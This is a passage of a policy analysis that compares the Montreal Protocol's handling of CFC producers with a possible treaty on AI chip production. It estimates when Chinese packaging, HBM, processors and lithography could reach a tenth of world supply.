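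The notes on If Anyone Builds It suggest monitoring the production of HBM and processor dies, then packaging, testing and server assembly, and key inputs such as EUV machines. Their draft would let members keep selling accelerators to one another, with a presumption that governments approve each sale, but not to other countries. If monitoring failed, the fallback would be a ban on making new AI chips, which would require less tracking of individual chips but would also prevent their harmless uses.

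For chipmaking equipment, the same draft drops the presumption of approval, even for sales between members. Otherwise a country could join the treaty, buy the machines to build its own supply chain, then withdraw and keep making chips for years.

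## How long each layer will stay concentrated

The counts of firms and governments needed for an agreement are accurate only until someone outside it learns to make the product. A competent chemical company could start making CFCs within a few years, and the Montreal Protocol survived by bringing the new producers in. In chipmaking, nearly all the serious attempts to enter are Chinese. Some have already produced a working product, while others probably need another decade.

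### CFC producers outside the treaty

China and India had not joined when the Protocol took effect in 1989. Both had growing demand for refrigerators and pointed out that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage, according to Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone*. McDonald thought they were also waiting to see how much help they would get switching to other chemicals. New producers could appear elsewhere too. Taiwan made no CFCs, and in late 1987 its government took eight of them off a list of chemicals it encouraged companies to produce, but Formosa Plastics still planned to start making them in 1989.

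The Protocol's trade bans were meant to discourage such plans. A country outside the treaty would lose its CFC supplies from members and its export market for refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1993 the parties dropped the most ambitious ban, on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, because they judged it impracticable. The bans exempted non-members that kept to the treaty's limits and reported their data, so Taiwan, which could not sign a United Nations treaty, had a way to keep trading. A chip treaty would need a similar exemption for TSMC's plants.

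The other inducement was money. Governments discussed a central fund at Helsinki in 1989 without agreeing on one, then created the Multilateral Fund in London in June 1990. Richer members pay into it, and it covers the extra cost of the switch in developing countries. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million promised if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. According to Third Bit, the fund mattered more than any other part of the treaty and had paid out over $4 billion by 2023. The dates when China and India joined fit either inducement, because members were due to stop exporting CFCs to non-members in 1993.

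Joining the Montreal Protocol did not stop India and China from increasing their output, because developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that India made about 1,400 tonnes of CFCs in 1981 and China made none. In 1995–1997, the baseline years for developing countries, India averaged about 22,600 tonnes a year and China about 47,000, weighted by ozone depletion potential. Together they made more than a fifth of what American companies had made in 1986. India exported about 70% of its output.

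In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their CFC plants by 2010, and China shut five of its last six plants in July 2007. Other donors paid Russia to stop production, which ended in 2000. The fund's payments came to about $3,200 per tonne of annual output for China and $3,600 for India. CFCs had sold for roughly $2,600 a tonne in the 1980s, so governments bought out the newcomers for less than a year and a half of sales at that price.

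A similar deal for chips would be much more expensive. SMIC's foundry sales ran at about $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT, the Chinese memory maker, sold DRAM at a rate of about $69 billion a year in the third quarter, though at very high prices. Payments on the CFC scale would therefore be around $100 billion for these two companies alone. China also wants both companies for its security, so money might not be enough.

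### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

Paying for the plants to close did not end production for good. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, then fell about half as fast. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, at the American government's atmospheric laboratory, showed that the decline had slowed because emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, higher than before. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, so the extra gas was coming from the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, it arrived together with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia.

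A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source using monitoring stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 readings jumped when the wind blew from eastern China. Using weather models to trace the air back, they found that emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations did not cover the rest of China or most other countries well enough to locate the remainder.

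The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese companies that made insulating foam. Eighteen of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11. They preferred it because it was cheaper than the legal alternative and worked well.

Illegal producers made much more CFC-11 than was emitted, because foam holds most of it for decades. The treaty's technical panel estimated their output at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. American companies made 91,600 tonnes in 1986, so within a few years the illegal producers had built an industry about half that size, in a country that had signed the treaty and taken money to close its plants.

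The episode ended quickly once it became public. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, seized stocks and prosecuted producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to around 52,000, close to their 2008–2012 average. However, the illegal production left 90,000 to 725,000 extra tonnes in foam and other products, which will leak for many years.

Illegal producers could start so easily because the chemistry is simple:

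CCl₄ + HF → CCl₃F + HCl

CFC production was much easier to enter than any layer of the AI chip supply chain is. Reacting carbon tetrachloride with hydrogen fluoride, with an antimony compound as the catalyst, replaces one chlorine atom with fluorine to make CFC-11. Replacing a second makes CFC-12. Chemical companies get carbon tetrachloride as a by-product of making common solvents, and they make hydrogen fluoride from the mineral fluorspar. China had plenty of both. The process dates from the 1930s, and a plant that makes other refrigerants can be adapted to it.

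### China's lithography machines

China has started making its own immersion DUV machines at Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna absorbed engineers from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027 for the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong.

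*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares those five machines with ASML's 130 a year. Twenty a year would also be few compared with the 340 or more imported DUV machines already in Chinese factories. Reuters' source said the Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. JPMorgan analysts also said that a chipmaker needs a machine that stays accurate over thousands of wafers, which a handful of early units cannot demonstrate.

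The Chinese machines also depend on foreign parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, summarises a Financial Times report that the leading model uses projection lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. TrendForce reports that some other critical parts come from Japan and that delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production in 2026. The supply of lenses is limited if they came out of used ASML machines, and Germany could stop the trade if someone is supplying new ones. An agreement that included Germany and Japan would still have some control over the Chinese machines, though probably less each year.

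EUV is much further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. The machine filled almost a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip by then. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, says former ASML engineers copied parts of the company's design and used components from older machines, some bought at auction. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing an EUV machine but did not say when it would be ready.

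Making a chip on a prototype is also a long way from building a machine that a factory can use. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes a 15-watt source that the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited in 2026 without switching it on. The company apparently measured the power at the plasma, before mirrors absorb some of the light, whereas ASML measures it further along. ASML's demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and its 250-watt sources arrived in 2018 and 2019. If Chinese companies took as long from a similar starting point, they would reach 250 watts, a quarter of what ASML has already demonstrated, in about 2037.

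AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history in the same way. That history gives a starting estimate of the late 2030s for commercial-scale Chinese EUV machines and the mid-2030s for immersion DUV. But ASML was first and didn't know which approaches would work. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks China will certainly manage EUV and that only the timing is in doubt, according to 최 in *중국 다음 굴기는 EUV...'中 맨해튼 프로젝트' 재조명*. China has also offered foreign-trained engineers signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan, and one former ASML light-source specialist and his team filed eight EUV patents in 18 months.

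ASML could buy the best parts from anywhere in the world, while China has to replace many of those suppliers as well as ASML. The mirrors are the hardest part to replace, and Chinese ones are still less accurate than Zeiss's. By the early 2030s China might have a slow, expensive machine that makes some chips, but it is unlikely to have one that could compete with ASML's before the second half of that decade.

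### Processors without EUV

SMIC already makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor without EUV, using repeated DUV exposures on its most advanced process, N+3. TechInsights took the chip apart, and its *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that the process was good enough for phones but would not be viable for data-centre AI chips, because too few of them would work.

The difference comes from die size. Suppose defects fall at random on the wafer and 60% of phone-sized chips have none. A die five times as large then has only an 8% chance of being free of defects (0.6⁵). Designers reduce this loss by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones, or by joining several smaller dies. These methods probably help explain how SMIC can reach even half the usual yield on Huawei's Ascend 950 accelerator, though it still needs twice as many wafers for each working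 chip. American Affairs also describes the yields as inconsistent, which makes it harder for Huawei to plan its output.

SMIC is still small in the market for advanced chips. To make a tenth of its and TSMC's combined advanced sales in the second quarter of 2026, SMIC would have needed to sell about $2.9 billion of advanced chips, nearly as much as it earned from all its chips.

Huawei is also trying to get more out of its existing process. It stacks or folds circuits to shorten the connections between them, a method it calls Logic Folding, and links many chips through its own network. It says that by 2031 its best chips will match the transistor density of an ordinary 1.4-nanometre process. That claim would need independent measurements to support it, and density alone would not solve the yield problem.

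### CXMT and high-bandwidth memory

China's progress is faster in memory. In October 2026 CXMT was preparing limited production of HBM3E, the type that earned most of the world's HBM revenue that spring. *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report in The Standard, said only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the older HBM3. The three established makers have moved on to HBM4, so CXMT is at least a generation behind.

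CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chipmakers cannot get enough memory. Some buy it through unofficial channels at several times the normal price. Four of them, including Huawei, raised the prices of their accelerators by 20% to 50% in 2026. At those prices, a factory can discard three-quarters of its output and still sell the rest. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the designer Cambricon are testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

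If CXMT devoted as large a share of its capacity to HBM as SK Hynix does, it might make roughly 4% of world supply at a 25% yield, or 11% at SK Hynix's 70% yield. With 11% of supply, CXMT would have to be part of any agreement covering 90% of HBM. These estimates use market shares from the third quarter of 2026, when CXMT had 9% of the DRAM market and SK Hynix had 29%, along with about 40% of HBM. On those shares, CXMT would start about 31% as many HBM wafers as SK Hynix. Both estimates are probably a little high, because they are based on DRAM revenue rather than capacity and don't account for CXMT's older equipment.

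CXMT may improve its yield quickly because it already has a large DRAM business to learn from. It has sent customers a second version with changes meant to raise yield.

### Huawei beside Nvidia

Chinese companies can already design accelerators, so the more important question is how many their suppliers can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000. The main reason for the gap is probably that SemiAnalysis counted processors made with memory that Huawei had stockpiled and dies that TSMC had produced for an intermediary before stopping the orders. Huawei's main chip that year, the Ascend 910C, did about 80% as many 16-bit calculations as an H100. On that basis, Huawei supplied roughly 1% of the computing power added worldwide in 2025 if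 Kessler was right, or 5% if SemiAnalysis was.

For 2026 the independent estimates are closer together. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of the computing power shipped in the second quarter at 3.2%. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, forecast in late 2025 that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Given Nvidia's share of the world total, his 2026 forecast implies a world share of about 2.5% for Huawei. He supports export controls, but his figure is within one percentage point of Epoch AI's.

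These shares cover only Huawei, and other Chinese companies also make accelerators. If Huawei makes only half of the Chinese total, China's share is between 5% and 6.5%. Given the margin of error in Epoch AI's figures, the true share might be as low as 3% or close to 10%.

Each Huawei chip is also weaker than Nvidia's. Huawei specifies the Ascend 950 at 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 and less than a quarter that of its B200. Huawei plans to reach the H100's level in late 2027. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, similarly places the best Chinese chips closer to Nvidia's hardware of about five years earlier than to its current products.

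Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C processors. SemiAnalysis estimated that it could do about two-thirds more calculations than Nvidia's 72-chip system of that time, using about four times the power. The higher power use is reasonable for Huawei because China has plenty of electricity, but the system also needs far more dies and memory stacks for the same work, and China is short of both.

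In McGuire's forecast, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia even though its output grows. If Nvidia's shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, as the world's have done recently, Huawei's output would still rise 2.5-fold over the two years in which it falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's. But if a treaty froze everyone else at the 2026 level and Huawei kept growing at that rate, Huawei would go from 3.2% to 10% of the frozen total by about the end of 2028.

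### Do the export controls delay Chinese entry?

Both sides of the argument over American export controls can cite the evidence above. Critics think the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy and develop domestic equipment that they would otherwise have ignored. ASML's finance chief has said that the MATCH Act would push China to build its own tools, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. He is not neutral, since ASML would lose sales under the act, but the dates give his view some support. Shanghai's state-owned investors founded Aishengna in August 2023, just as the Japanese and Dutch controls were coming into force. Huawei's role also matters, and in Stanciuc's article the Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan compares the company to a project manager for the whole DUV effort. An unproven Chinese machine needs a factory willing to try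 it, and SMIC would have had little reason to take that risk while it could order freely from ASML.

Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone that went on sale in 2023 even though the controls were supposed to keep Huawei out of 5G. The example shows that the controls did not stop Huawei, but not that they sped up its progress. SMIC made the phone's processor on imported machines that the early controls had allowed.

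Supporters of the controls point to what China still cannot buy or make. According to TrendForce, Chinese chip executives wrote in *Science and Technology Review* that American policy was trying to hold them back in design software, silicon wafers and chipmaking equipment, above all EUV. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power of Chinese companies. China's chip ambitions also predate the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment has been working on lithography since 2002. Reuters' sources date CXMT's work on HBM3E to as early as 2024, so it may have begun before Washington restricted HBM exports that December.

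Gaps in the controls gave Chinese companies time. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that Chinese firms were buying large numbers of advanced DUV machines because many of the bans named particular companies rather than covering the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, each toolmaker it studied more than doubled the share of its revenue that came from Chinese state-owned firms. The committee wants tighter controls, but its figures also show that Chinese companies chose foreign machines when they could get them.

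The controls probably reduce the number of chips China can make now and increase its spending on replacements that will arrive later. The reduction is easy to see in the yields and in Huawei's output. The later effect is harder to measure because nobody knows how hard China would have tried without the controls. The Netherlands has never allowed sales of EUV machines to China. That ban is the main reason the Shenzhen project exists, but China is still years from a usable machine. The reduction seems to matter more for limiting chips over the next five years, while the extra Chinese investment could matter more for an agreement meant to last twenty.

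### The order in which the layers are likely to open

A supplier outside an agreement becomes a serious problem when it can make about a tenth of the supply the agreement covers. The table gives rough estimates of when Chinese companies could reach that point if the agreement froze the rest of the world at its 2026 output. The estimates assume that China stays outside the agreement and keeps its present access to foreign parts.

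| Layer | Chinese supply in late 2026 | A tenth of 2026 world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | In use for Huawei's accelerators | 2027–2030 |
| Accelerator design | Huawei at about 3% of world computing power | 2027–2030 |
| HBM | Limited HBM3E production at 20–30% yield | 2028–2031 |
| Advanced processors | SMIC, at about half the usual yield | 2029–2033 |
| Immersion DUV machines | About five machines, still in testing | 2028–2035 |
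| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no chips | 2033–2040 |

Packaging comes first because it does not need the finest lithography, and Chinese companies already join Huawei's processors to their memory. Its date is less certain than its place in the order because there are few public figures on Chinese packaging capacity. Accelerator design comes equally early, but limited supply from SMIC and CXMT holds Chinese designers back. If they could order from TSMC and the Korean memory makers, they would reach a tenth much sooner.

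The range for DUV machines is wide because the early date depends on how many machines are made, and the late date on when chipmakers could rely on them for high-volume production. A tenth of ASML's yearly output is 13 machines, and Aishengna's plan for 2027 would exceed that. The forecast based on ASML's history puts reliable high-volume use in the mid-2030s. In the meantime, SMIC can expand with the imported machines it already has, so China could reach a tenth in advanced processors before it does in lithography.

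A tenth of ASML's 2025 EUV sales is only about five machines a year. Five poor machines would be worth much less than five of ASML's, so the later part of that range seems more likely. The biggest uncertainty is whether Chinese optics improve steadily or remain stalled, and outsiders would probably learn the answer late because the laboratories are secret.

All these periods are longer than the one CFC producers had. Formosa Plastics expected to start making CFCs about two years after the treaty was signed, and the illegal plants in eastern China seem to have reached a large scale within a year or two. Chinese HBM has taken at least two years to reach even limited production, although the company making it already made memory. An agreement on chips would have about two to five years before outside supply of packaging or HBM became a problem, and perhaps ten years for EUV machines.
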